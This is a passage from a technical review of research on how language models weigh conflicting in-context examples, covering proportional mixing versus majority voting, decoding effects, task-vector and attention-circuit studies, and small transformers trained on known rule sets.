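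Prompts with examples of only one task would help to separate these explanations, because they measure the second factor directly. Dividing an answer's probability by that factor gives the probability of its task. If difficulty is the cause, the harder task's answer stays below 100% even when all the examples show that task. A prior instead makes the two answers equally likely at an uneven mix of examples, and each answer still reaches nearly 100% when all the examples show its task.

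*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (2026) has a control of this kind. It mixes the vectors of two words instead of two sets of examples, and includes an item only if each word, unmixed, gives its own answer at least 50% probability. The same control for Xiong and colleagues' prompts would also need pure prompts as long as the mixed ones. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model answered questions about a story perfectly when the prompt contained only that story, but got about 75% right when the prompt contained eight stories.

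Language models may also find some splits hard to produce, whatever the examples show. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for prompts that would make models output chosen probability distributions, and found that distributions of moderate entropy were harder to reach than very concentrated or very even ones. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested prompts that state the odds in words, such as a request to answer "1" with a probability of 40%, and found that models struggle with these too. Stated odds may involve a different mechanism from examples, but both results make exact proportionality less likely.

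### Larger models and larger majorities

Within the Qwen-1.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Xiong and colleagues found that larger models came closer to the mixture. They used 60 examples of six tasks on a two-digit number: repeat it, negate it, add 1, subtract 1, double it or square it. They measured the mismatch as

KL = Σ P(task) × log(P(task) / D(task)),

where P is the probability of a task's correct answer and D is its share of the examples. With six equal shares, the KL is 0 for a perfect match, 0.29 if one answer gets half and the others a tenth each, and 1.79 if one answer gets everything.

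A lower value could mean a weaker prior, but it could also mean better arithmetic, since a model that can't square numbers will give the square little probability in any mixture. It is also unclear how the researchers treated probability given to wrong answers. If they left it out without rescaling the rest, a model that gave each correct answer 1/12 and the other half to wrong answers would score −0.35, which is lower than the score for a perfect match.

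Comparing two mixtures from the same prompts gives a sharper test, because a fixed prior or difficulty would affect both equally and cancel out. In the first mixture, every task had 10 examples. In the second, "add 1" had 30 and the other tasks had 6 each. On the proportional account, moving from the first to the second should multiply the odds of "add 1" against any other task by five. Under the Bayesian formula with e = 0.1, the odds would be multiplied by 9²⁴.

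*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) varied the number of examples of each task, using queries that required combining two simple tasks. Examples of the combined task raised accuracy. Adding examples of the simple tasks lowered it substantially on harder combinations but had little effect on some others. So even correct examples of another task can interfere, though we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the interference is proportional.

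### Mixed prompts inside the model

Xiong and colleagues also looked for the mixture inside Llama-3 8B, using task vectors from the residual stream rather than from individual heads. For each task, they ran the model on 100 prompts of 60 examples, recorded the vector at the last equals sign in every layer, and averaged each layer's vectors over the prompts. They then inserted the averages into prompts with a query but no examples, and chose the layer where this worked best. That was layer 14 for copying and adding, and layer 19 for writing numbers in French, German or Italian.

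On a two-dimensional plot, the vectors from mixed prompts lay between those of the pure tasks, at positions that varied with the proportions of the mixture. An equal mixture of three tasks fell near the middle, and mixtures of two tasks fell roughly on the line between those two. The researchers chose the plot's two axes to separate the tasks, and the plot leaves out most of what each vector contains.

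This could happen without the model inferring anything about the rules. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples before it. If so, three addition examples and one subtraction example would produce a vector closer to addition. Later layers could still turn that vector into a majority vote or add a prior.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found a similar arrangement with a Bayesian interpretation. They trained small transformers on sequences from three sources, such as three biased dice. The vectors in the residual stream were close to weighted averages of three task vectors, and the weights tracked the probability of each die given the rolls so far. The weights affected the output, because substituting random weights moved the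 model's predictions towards the corresponding mixture, reducing the KL divergence between them from 0.11 to 0.03. But each sequence came from a single die, so a vector between the task vectors reflected uncertainty about which die it was.

Adding examples in the same ratio would show whether the vector follows a share of the examples or a probability of this kind, because only the share would stay the same. Xiong and colleagues' result supports the share if their mixed prompts were as long as the pure ones. With 60 examples, even a split of 32 to 28 gives one task a lead of four. At e = 0.1, that lead should have moved the vector almost all the way to that task if the vector followed the probability.

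There is also evidence from pretrained models that the weight on a task is not simply its share of the examples. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 8B lists of statements by one persona, and the weight on that persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128, even though every statement came from that persona. This may be compatible with the arithmetic result, because one line of arithmetic usually identifies the operation, while one statement rarely identifies a persona.

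Xiong and colleagues tested whether a mixed vector is enough to produce mixed answers. They took the vectors of two pure tasks, V₁ and V₂, and inserted λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂ into prompts with no examples. Both tasks' answers appeared, and their probabilities changed with λ. But the mixed vector only partly reproduced the effect of real mixed examples, because irrelevant answers received more probability and the relationship with λ was less linear.

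The curvature may arise because later layers convert the vector to logits roughly linearly, so equal steps in λ produce equal steps in log-odds, not in probability. Suppose each pure vector favours its own answer by 150 to 1. A mix of 75% of the first vector and 25% of the second would then give the second answer a probability of about 8%, not 25%. The model would need a further correction to make the probabilities match the proportions in the mix.

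Some of the missing information may be at other positions. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) compares replacing vectors at one position with replacing them throughout the examples, and reports that the first method fails. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that, for answers with several subtasks, a vector from the token before the answer did not carry the later parts. A number written in German or Italian can take several tokens, which may be why irrelevant answers received so much probability in the translation test.

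### What the seven-layer construction proves

In Xiong and colleagues' theoretical construction, described earlier, a separate attention head for each task tests every example against that task. The fraction of examples that match, p, determines the weight of that task's answer to the query.

The weight isn't exactly proportional, though. The proof uses 1 / (1 + e^(1 − 2p)), where e is the base of natural logarithms, and this equals p only when p is one half. In the puzzle from the first section, the formula gives addition 0.62, subtraction 0.38 and multiplication 0.27. No example in the puzzle shows multiplication, and the models of Jiao and colleagues gave almost no weight to rules absent from the examples. Xiong and colleagues note that the proof's own multiplication step could be made more accurate.

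The proof uses parameters set by hand, so it is no evidence that training leads to this solution. Researchers could look for the solution in a trained model by testing whether the vector at each example's answer marks the matching task, and whether changing those marks changes the weights.

### How decoding hides the minority task

Xiong and colleagues read the probabilities directly. Experiments that record only the model's written answers also depend on how each answer is chosen from those probabilities, which can make a proportional model look like one that follows the majority. Greedy decoding, which Jiao and colleagues used, has this effect in full because it always picks the most probable token. Sampling at a temperature T below 1 has a partial effect, which grows as T falls, because it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. The table shows how often an exactly proportional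 model would write the minority's answer if each answer were a single token.

| Examples | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 37.5% | 26.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| 3 and 1 | 25% | 10% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 7 and 1 | 12.5% | 2% | 0.04% | 0% |

At temperature T = 0.25, odds of 3 to 1 become 81 to 1, the same odds that the Bayesian formula gives for the puzzle at e = 0.1. Greedy decoding exaggerates priors too. When the prompt has equal numbers of examples of each task, a 51% to 49% preference for one task produces that task's answer every time. A researcher who saw only the generated text might therefore conclude that the model takes a strict majority vote when the examples are uneven and has an overwhelming prior when they are even, although its probabilities are almost proportional to the mix of examples.

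Longer answers also hide the mixture. Once a model has written "cent" as the start of 174 in French, it will almost certainly continue in French, even if numerals had most of the probability one token earlier. Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse" and regard it as a limitation. But a proportional model should also continue in French, because none of the tasks has an answer that begins in French and ends in digits. Researchers have to run each complete answer through the model and multiply its token probabilities to measure the minority task's probability, as Xiong and colleagues did.

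Committing to the first token can also hide the most common task. The number 174 is "cent soixante-quatorze" in French and "centosettantaquattro" in Italian. Suppose the model gives the German answer a probability of 40% and the French and Italian answers 30% each, and the French and Italian answers both start with the token "cent". That token has a probability of 60%, so greedy decoding chooses it and never produces the German answer.

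Xiong and colleagues hope for decoding methods that keep several tasks going at once. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It studied models that reason with continuous vectors instead of words, and found that only models trained from scratch for this carried several possibilities forward together. It attributes the failure of pretrained models to their having been trained to predict one discrete token at a time.

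The effect of decoding accumulates when a model answers a series of questions and its answers stay in the prompt. For example, a proportional model might start with three additions and one subtraction. If it samples at T = 1, subtraction's expected share stays at 25%, in line with the martingale property described earlier. With greedy decoding, every new answer uses addition, so after four questions the prompt contains seven additions and one subtraction, and subtraction's probability has fallen to 12.5%.

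## Circuits that combine examples

A model that weighs each rule in proportion to its examples can look as if it takes a majority vote when we see only its written answers. The clearest evidence of counting would therefore be a part of the model whose activity rises with each example of one rule, falls with each example of the rival rule, and stays the same when the examples are reordered. Researchers have traced several circuits, sets of components that together produce a behaviour, through which examples affect the answer. They mostly used prompts whose examples agree, so we have to infer how these circuits would handle an outlier.

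### From separate examples to a task

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced how information moves between examples in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It used five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. Each prompt had three or ten examples.

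They treated every input, every output and the separator before the answer as a point, and attention from one point to an earlier one as a link. To cut a link, they replaced the information it carries with what it would carry in a prompt of random words. They did this in every layer and head at once, and left all other links intact. If the model stays accurate when only a few links remain, those links are sufficient for the task.

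The simplest set of links handles the examples separately. Each output reads its own input, and the final separator reads all the outputs and the query. Xiong and colleagues' seven-layer construction also checks each example by itself, then averages the results. The table shows accuracy with ten examples. The last column shows results after the researchers added links between examples wherever the task needed them.

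| Task | Full model | Examples read separately | Chosen circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Present to past | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |

Reading the examples separately is nearly enough for three tasks but loses about half the accuracy on the other two. Each task had 100 test queries, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. In the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, separate reading did even worse on capitalisation (16% and 34%), but the gap on capital cities shrank to about 10 points. The links between examples act mainly in the lower half of the layers, and the final separator gathers the results mainly in the middle and upper layers.

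A shortage of votes does not explain the failures. With separate reading, accuracy on capitalisation was 53% with three examples and 55% with ten, and on capitals it was 40% and 41%. The links between examples mostly carry the type of output, such as capitalised words or cities, and only sometimes the rule itself. In the arithmetic puzzle, type is no help, because addition and subtraction both turn two digits into a number. (Cutting the links may also do some damage of its own, because each example is then read among random words instead of alone.)

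In the athlete task, the circuit kept over 90% of its accuracy when Bakalova and colleagues supplied the final separator with information from prompts that paired athletes with the wrong sports. The examples only needed to have athletes as inputs and sports as outputs. A wrong sport is therefore not a vote for a different rule in this task, and the model could answer correctly despite an outlier without needing the other examples to outvote it.

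### Why the examples are not independent votes

In the formula for a weighted vote, each line adds its own amount to the total, whatever the other lines show. If later lines also take in information from earlier ones, their contributions overlap. In a toy model, each line's reading is +1 for addition or −1 for subtraction, plus half the reading of the line before. The puzzle's four lines have readings of 1, 1.5, −0.25 and 0.875, for a total of 3.125. Moving the outlier to the first line would lower the total to 2.375, and moving it to the last line would raise it to 4.125.

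This is still a weighted vote. The first line counts for 1.875, because it also affects the three lines after it, and the others count for 1.75, 1.5 and 1. Links between examples can thus create a position effect, in this case favouring early lines, even if the final pooling weights every line equally. A patch could miss this effect if it restored only what the last position reads directly from the outlier's line. The total would then rise by 2 wherever the outlier stood, and the outlier's traces in later lines would remain.

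The vote is no longer a sum of separate contributions when an example's weight depends on what the other examples show. Bakalova and colleagues found this dependence with verbs such as "put", whose past tense looks the same as the present. An example like "put, put" fits both copying and the past-tense task. In their test, all ten examples fit the past tense and seven also fit copying, so a correct tally favours the past tense by three.

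The full model got 95% of these prompts right. When it processed each example separately, it got 56% right, and most of its errors were copies of the query. Adding links between neighbouring examples raised accuracy to 68%, and a larger set of links, including those through the separators, raised it to 90%.

The researchers then changed the information that the final separator received from some of the lines in this last circuit. Replacing the information from the seven ambiguous lines made almost no difference. When they replaced the information from the three clear lines with information from a prompt of only clear examples, accuracy fell from 90% to 46%, even though the replacements also came from correct past-tense examples. So the model represents a clear example differently when its neighbours are ambiguous, and that difference helps it choose the right task.

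This rules out independent votes on these prompts, including votes weighted only by position. A model could still count, if it first used the other lines to interpret each example. A Bayesian predictor could also pass its current estimate from line to line, so this doesn't rule out the prior account either.

The result also suggests that an outlier could outweigh the majority without a prior or a favoured position, if a line that differs from its neighbours gets a stronger representation and so has more influence than its share of the prompt. But the three clear lines in the verb test were compatible with the rest of the prompt, while an outlier contradicts it, so the effect may not carry over. Researchers could check for interactions between two lines by changing the rule on one, then on only the other, then on both. If the lines contribute independently, the change in log-odds from changing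 both equals the sum of the two separate changes.

### A circuit that strengthens with more examples

Another circuit handles patterns of arbitrary words, such as this one:

```
lamp river lamp
stone apple stone
cloud pencil
```

The examples follow the pattern ABA, so the next word is "cloud". Under ABB it would be "pencil". In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues (2025) found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence to solve this task.

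1. Abstraction heads represent each word by its role, A or B.
2. Symbolic induction heads continue the sequence of roles, much as ordinary induction heads continue a sequence of words.
3. Retrieval heads find the word that has the predicted role in the query.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Melissa Wessel's 2026 ICML workshop paper, follows this circuit from one example to ten. Wessel patched single heads between prompts with different patterns and measured how far the log-odds moved between the two answers. In Gemma 2 2B, the same few heads stood out at every number of examples, even with one, when the model got only 17% of ABA prompts right. The strongest induction head's contribution to the ABB pattern grew from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten. The table gives the average over both patterns for one leading induction head in each model.

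| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.40 | 2.73 | 5.78 | 9.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.47 | 2.55 | 4.60 | 6.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.20 | 3.51 | 2.59 | 1.67 |

In the first row, the score very nearly doubles from one example to two and again from two to four, as it would if each example added a fixed amount to the log-odds. From four to ten it grows by a factor of 1.6, rather than the 2.5 that fixed additions would give. This would happen if extra examples counted for less in longer prompts. Qwen's leading head peaks at two examples and then declines, perhaps because the work spreads to other heads.

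The early scores should be read with some caution because Wessel calculated them only from prompts that the model answered correctly. Given one example, Gemma answered fewer than half of the prompts correctly, and the circuit was probably unusually active on those.

More importantly, every prompt contained a single pattern. Going from one example to ten raises both the number of supporting examples and the lead over the rival rule by the same amount, so a head that tracks the number would behave the same as one that tracks the lead. A signal proportional to the pattern's share of the examples would stay constant, because that share is always 100%, although it could still grow if the model needed several examples to recognise the pattern. Mixed prompts would separate these possibilities. With seven examples of one pattern and one of the other, the lead is six, so a head that tracks the lead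 should score the same as it does with six examples of the first pattern and none of the other.

### Machinery in the weights is not a preference

Wessel also patched these heads' outputs from longer prompts into shorter ones. When the shorter prompt had one ABA example, inserting outputs from a ten-example prompt raised Gemma's accuracy from 17% to 88%. With no examples, accuracy rose from 1% to 56%, and inserting the outputs of random heads did not help. The same two-word query led to A when the outputs came from an ABA prompt and to B when they came from an ABB prompt.

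The model must therefore have the machinery for both patterns before it reads any examples. This supports the memorised-prior account's claim that the patterns are stored in the weights, but not its claim that the model prefers one of them, since a circuit that can carry out either pattern is compatible with any strength of preference or none. To show a preference, we would need to see the model follow one pattern when the examples support both equally, or follow it after fewer examples than it needs for the other.

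Other results suggest a preference for ABB. With one example, Gemma got 57% right on ABB but only 17% on ABA. With no examples, it completed the query with B on 7.5% of prompts and with A on 1%. But ABB ends by repeating the previous word, so a general tendency to repeat the latest word would have the same effect without any preference between the patterns.

The circuit also needs a strong input. Wessel built a task vector from 29 heads and added it to prompts without examples. Accuracy on ABA was 2% with the vector at its natural strength and 86% at 25 times that strength. When she switched off the retrieval heads, accuracy with the stronger vector was only 13%. A rule can be available in the weights but have almost no effect until something activates it, so its presence alone can't explain why one outlier beats several majority examples.

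### Heads that count words

The most literal evidence of counting comes from GPT-2 small, an older and smaller model. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the outputs of its attention heads as explicit rules. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head and looked for the earlier words that raise or lower each of the autoencoder's components, or features.

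One feature becomes active at the end of a web address, when "com" follows "://". The word "twitter" elsewhere in the text draws the head's attention away and weakens the feature. When many words compete like this, a count-based rule can arise. Some occurrences raise the feature's activation and others lower it, so the feature is active only if the first kind is more frequent.

A simplified attention head shows how close this is to a vote. Suppose the head gives equal attention to every example, adding 1 for rule A and subtracting 1 for rule B. Because attention weights add up to 1, the head outputs an average:

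output = (nA − nB) / (nA + nB + s).

Here s is the attention that goes to a neutral position, often the first token of the prompt, measured in units of the attention given to one example. If s is zero, the output is 0.5 for both 3 to 1 and 6 to 2, so it depends only on the proportion of examples supporting each rule. If s is 4, the outputs are 0.25 and 0.33, so the size of the lead also matters. As in Xiong and colleagues' construction, the last step determines whether the result is a vote or a proportional response, so finding such a head would not be enough to show which of the two accounts is right.

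Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few counting features. The one they illustrate, in head 10 of the first layer, tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. It counts one word and doesn't make the comparison between two patterns that a vote requires.

It is also very different from counting abstract rules. The first layer can recognise "games" because the word is the same token each time. To recognise 8 ? 6 = 14 and 3 ? 5 = 8 as two cases of addition, a model must work out a relation between three numbers. In Jiao and colleagues' probes, the operations emerged most clearly at about layers 5 to 20, so a head that counts operations would have to read them at that depth or later. Friedman and colleagues' rules described the higher layers of GPT-2 less accurately than the lower ones.

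Gao and Gao found a cruder kind of counting in the base version of Qwen3-4B, in their task of labelling sentences with arbitrary words. Heads in the early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice, and this signal helps to switch on the heads that copy labels. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per label, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. The signal applies to the whole prompt, so a label that appears once can benefit when other labels are repeated, whereas in a vote more examples of one option can only make its rival less likely to win.

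As prompts get longer, the copying heads' total attention to matching examples does not grow in proportion to the number of those examples. One of the most selective heads gave 18% of its attention to six matching examples and 19% to nine, so roughly the same attention was spread over more examples. If the matching examples had different labels, a head like this would tend to pass on each label in proportion to its share of them.

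### Following the most similar example

So far every example has had the same influence on every query. A model could instead give more weight to the examples that most resemble the query, so the winning rule would depend on the query.

This idea predates the discovery of most of the circuits above. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, tested it with inputs that have two features. For example, a prompt might label a red circle and a red square "dax" and a blue square "wug", with a blue circle as the query. A rule based on colour gives "wug". By likeness alone, the two labels are equally good, because the blue circle shares one feature with the red circle and one with the blue square. Small transformers trained on artificial data chose the two labels equally often. A language model with a billion parameters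 also relied on likeness, while one with 70 billion relied partly on rules. When the researchers trained a small transformer on prompts that required a rule, it learned to use rules too, so the preference for likeness is not built into the architecture.

Gao and Gao show how attention heads can do this. At the position of each label, the model stores the label together with the class of the sentence before it, such as complaint or compliment. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels stored with a matching class. These heads respond to similarity of class rather than wording. In six-example prompts, replacing one example's sentence with one from the other class lowered the log-odds of the right label by 2.87 on average, while replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed them by only 0.08.

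Kowalyshyn and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, studied how models learn the structure of a graph from their prompt. They concluded that induction circuits, which copy earlier patterns, probably work in parallel with inference of the structure.

To see how similarity could decide the puzzle, change its query to 7 ? 1. The outlier, 7 ? 2 = 5, is now the only example that starts with the same digit. If a head gives it an attention score d higher than the others, its weight is exp(d) times theirs. It outweighs three additions when d exceeds log 3, or 1.1, and seven when d exceeds log 7, or 1.95. The model would then subtract and answer 6, although most examples show addition and it has no prior for subtraction. (The head would have to pass on the operation, since literal copying fails here as it did in the original puzzle.)

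Differences of this size seem possible but not typical. In twelve-example prompts with two classes, the most selective of Gao and Gao's heads gave 60–80% of their attention to the six matching examples, so each matching example got at least 1.5 to 4 times as much as each of the others. For a typical head, the factor was about 1.2 to 1.5, well short of the three that a single outlier needs when outnumbered 3 to 1.

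Some evidence suggests that similarity to the query does not generally explain which examples heads attend to. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* proposed, based on text classification, that heads attend most to examples resembling the query. Bakalova and colleagues tested this on their five tasks. They took the vectors that determine where the final separator attends and replaced them with vectors from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy changed by no more than about 4 points, and they concluded that attention does not favour similar examples.

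However, all the examples in those prompts showed the same task. A head that attended mostly to the most similar example would still collect the same task if the replacement moved its attention to another example. The test shows that the distribution of attention hardly matters when the examples agree, but the distribution could still decide the answer when they disagree.

The invented-word task shows how easily unintended similarities can arise. In Jiao and colleagues' sample prompt, the query is "zandolex frivenmox" and the outlier is "zandolex glemorax". Of the four nouns in the examples, only the outlier's ends in x, like the query's. A model that compared spellings might copy "blue" from the outlier for reasons unrelated to the outlier's position or to how common the word is. Because the outlier appeared on each line in turn, this should not favour one line on average, but it could concentrate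 the losses in certain questions.

Changing the query while keeping the examples fixed would test this directly. The majority-vote, memorised-prior, proportional and position accounts all predict the same balance between the rules for every query, apart from differences in difficulty. The similarity account predicts more subtraction for queries that resemble the subtraction example. Swapping the rules while keeping all the inputs would then separate similarity from a prior, because a model that relies on similarity should still follow the example that resembles the query when that example shows addition. A first check could use Jiao and colleagues' existing outputs, sorting the arithmetic prompts by how many digits the query shares with the outlier.

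## Models trained on a known set of rules

Researchers could estimate a language model's prior by swapping the rules in a prompt, but they couldn't check the estimate because nobody knows how often each rule appeared in the model's training text. They can avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial sequences. They choose the rules and how often each one appears, so they can calculate what an ideal predictor would answer and compare the model's answers with it.

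### Two ideal predictors and an urn

The comparison uses the two ideal Bayesian predictors mentioned earlier, which differ only in the rules they consider. The memorising predictor considers only the rules seen in training, while the generalising predictor considers every rule the data source could have produced.

In one test by Wurgaft and colleagues, each rule is an urn with its own mix of balls. The model sees a series of draws, with each ball returned to the urn, and predicts the next one. Their urns held 8 to 16 kinds of ball, but two colours are enough to show the difference. Suppose the source produces urns with any share of red, all equally likely, but training included only two of them, one 90% red and the other 10% red. The prompt shows three red balls and one blue.

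The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each colour and divides by the new total, as in the earlier example of the coin of unknown bias. This gives red a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67.

The memorising predictor has to work out which urn the balls came from. The mostly red urn produces this sequence with probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729, and the mostly blue urn with probability 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009. If the two urns were equally common in training, the odds are 81 to 1 for the mostly red one, and the probability that the next ball is red is

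(81/82) × 0.9 + (1/82) × 0.1 ≈ 0.89.

If the mostly blue urn was 99 times as common in training, the odds of the mostly red urn against the mostly blue one become 81 to 99. The probability that the next ball is red is then 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1, or 0.46, so the predictor predicts blue although only one of the four balls drawn was blue. The table shows how the probability of red changes with the number of draws.

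| Draws | Generalising | Memorising, urns equally common | Memorising, blue urn 99 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 3 red, 1 blue | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 6 red, 2 blue | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 30 red, 10 blue | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

As more balls are drawn in the same ratio, the generalising predictor's probability for red approaches 0.75, red's share of the draws, which is consistent with the proportional account. The memorising predictor's probability approaches 0.90 instead, because none of its urns is 75% red. Its prior over the urns has a large effect on the prediction after four balls but almost none after forty.

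The two predictors become hard to tell apart when training includes enough urns. With five equally common urns that are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% red, after three reds and a blue the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.68, and the generalising predictor gives it 0.67. A test to distinguish them therefore has to use few enough rules for their predictions to differ clearly.

### Conflict under the two predictors

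Wurgaft and colleagues also trained models on linear regression and classification. In the regression setting, a rule is a list of weights, and each output is the weighted sum of the input numbers plus a little noise. The memorising predictor checks how well each list of weights from training fits the examples. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard way of estimating weights that pulls them slightly towards zero.

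In the classification setting, the prompt contains noisy items labelled 0 or 1, and the query is another noisy version of one of them. The memorising predictor compares the query with the items stored from training and ignores the labels in the prompt. The generalising predictor copies labels from the prompt, giving more weight to items that resemble the query.

The formulas show what each predictor would do with conflicting examples, although none of these prompts was designed to contain a conflict. In a regression with a single input that always equals 1, three examples might have the output 2 and one the output −2. Ridge regression would estimate a weight close to 1 and predict about 1, which fits neither rule. A memorising predictor that had seen only the weights 2 and −2 in training would predict 2. In classification, if three items labelled 1 and one labelled 0 are all equally similar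 to the query, the generalising predictor gives label 1 a probability of 75%. The memorising predictor gives whatever label the query item had in training, regardless of the majority.

A generalising predictor can respond proportionally to a conflict or blend the rules into an answer that matches neither, depending on the kind of rule. A memorising predictor may use the prompt to recognise a rule or hardly use it at all, so knowing that a model memorises is not enough to predict how it would treat an outlier.

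### How the number of rules and the length of training matter

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers with 4 to 4,096 different rules, a number they call task diversity, usually for 100,000 steps. To place a model between the two predictors, they measured how far its predictions were from each:

relative distance = ½ × [1 + (distance to generalising − distance to memorising) / distance between the two].

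The result is 0 if the model matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising one. For a simple illustration, let distance be the difference in the probability of red. A model that gives red 0.80 after three reds and a blue is 0.13 from the generalising predictor and 0.09 from the memorising one, and the two predictors are 0.22 apart. Its relative distance is about 0.60. (The researchers used a divergence between whole probability distributions for the urns and classification, and squared error for regression.)

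A model that behaves like neither predictor can also score 0.5 if it is equally far from both. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore report the absolute distances too. They found that one predictor or the other accounts for most of the models' behaviour, except very early in training and near the boundary between the two.

After a fixed amount of training, models trained on few rules behaved like the memorising predictor, and models trained on many rules behaved like the generalising one. Models trained on an intermediate number of rules first came close to the generalising predictor, then later moved to the memorising one and lost their ability to handle new rules. Researchers call this transient generalisation.

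Raventós, Paul and colleagues popularised the idea of a threshold in task diversity with their 2023 work on linear regression. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, that team found that transformers trained on more than a critical number of tasks behaved like ridge regression, and claimed that further training would only bring them closer to it. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim about further training. Their own regression models with 256 and 512 rules moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor during training, but approached the memorising predictor faster. The models were still generalising well when training ended, so the dispute is about how they would eventually behave if it continued.

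### A weighted average of the two predictors

To explain the shift, Wurgaft and colleagues modelled a transformer's output as an average of the two predictors' outputs. The weight on the memorising predictor comes from its log-odds against the generalising one:

log-odds = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here N is the number of training steps, and L_G and L_M are the two predictors' average errors on the training data. K_G and K_M are their complexities, estimated by the compressed size of their code and stored data. The memorising predictor usually has the lower error, but it has to store every rule, so its complexity grows with the number of rules. Early in training, the second term is larger and favours the simpler predictor. The first term grows with N and eventually becomes larger, but this takes longer when there are more rules.

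Like the log-odds formula for two rules, this formula has a constant term and an evidence term. But its evidence comes from training, and its odds are between two ways of predicting. It also discounts training steps the same way Bigelow and colleagues discounted examples in a long prompt.

Only α, β and γ are free parameters. The researchers fitted them to 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity in each experiment and kept the rest for testing. Across 72 experiments, each with 11 training runs, the averages were an R² of 0.97 in regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and an agreement of 0.92 in classification. The predicted weights also correlated with the measured relative distances at 0.98 or above, although the researchers had not fitted the formula to those distances.

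These are impressive figures for three parameters, but the researchers also adjusted the complexity estimate in three of the classification experiments. It had failed to favour memorisation when there were few rules, so they multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. The formula also applies only after an initial period of training. More important for conflicting examples, the researchers tested it on prompts generated by rules from training, and they list extending it to other prompts as future work.

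An averaging model could also be mistaken for a proportional one. If it weights the two predictors equally and the urns are equally common, it gives red a probability of (0.67 + 0.89)/2, or 0.78, after three reds and a blue, which is close to red's share of 0.75. More draws in the same ratio would distinguish the two models, since the average rises to 0.82 after 30 reds and 10 blues.

### Four phases in a two-layer transformer

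Comparing a model's outputs with those of ideal predictors cannot show how the model produces its outputs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits in a small transformer with two layers and vectors of 64 numbers. They trained it on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain is a 10 by 10 table that gives the probability of moving from each of ten states to every state, including itself. They drew K random tables before training and generated each sequence from one of them, so K is the task diversity.

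A model can predict such a sequence from how often each state occurs, which they call 1-point statistics, or from how often each state follows each other state, 2-point statistics. Take a simpler chain with three states and this sequence:

```
A B A B A C A
```

A has occurred four times out of seven, so a generalising predictor with 1-point statistics gives A the highest probability, (4 + 1)/(7 + 3) = 0.5. But the current state is A, and B has followed A twice, C once and A never. The generalising predictor with 2-point statistics therefore gives B the highest probability, (2 + 1)/(3 + 3) = 0.5, and gives A 0.17. The memorising predictors use the same statistics to identify which of the K tables produced the sequence, then take the next-state probabilities from that table.

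This gives four predictors. Gibson and colleagues found a phase of training that matches each one, reproducing an earlier result. Every model started with 1-point generalisation. With few chains, models moved to 1-point memorisation and gradually to 2-point memorisation. With many chains, they switched abruptly to 2-point generalisation. With an intermediate number, they generalised with 2-point statistics for a time and later memorised.

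The researchers tracked these changes with four measures of attention. Two are how much the first layer attends to the previous state and how much the second layer attends to states that came right after earlier occurrences of the current state. The other two are the effective number of positions each layer attends to, calculated as the exponential of the entropy of its attention weights. For example, this number is 4 when a layer splits its attention equally among four positions.

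| Phase | Layer 1: attention to the previous state | Layer 2: attention to what followed the current state | Layer 1: positions covered | Layer 2: positions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-point generalising | Low | Low | Many | Not decisive |
| 1-point memorising | Low | Low | Many | Not decisive |
| 2-point generalising | High | High | Few | Fewer |
| 2-point memorising | High | Low | Few | Many |

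In both 1-point phases, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, which gives it the frequency of each state. In the generalising circuit, a feedforward block turns those frequencies directly into a prediction, and the current state has almost no effect. The memorising circuit combines the frequencies with the current state, and two feedforward blocks retrieve the matching row of a stored table. Someone who examined only the attention heads could not tell these phases apart. Jiao and colleagues' search for the heads behind outlier errors had the same limitation.

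### Matching or recognising

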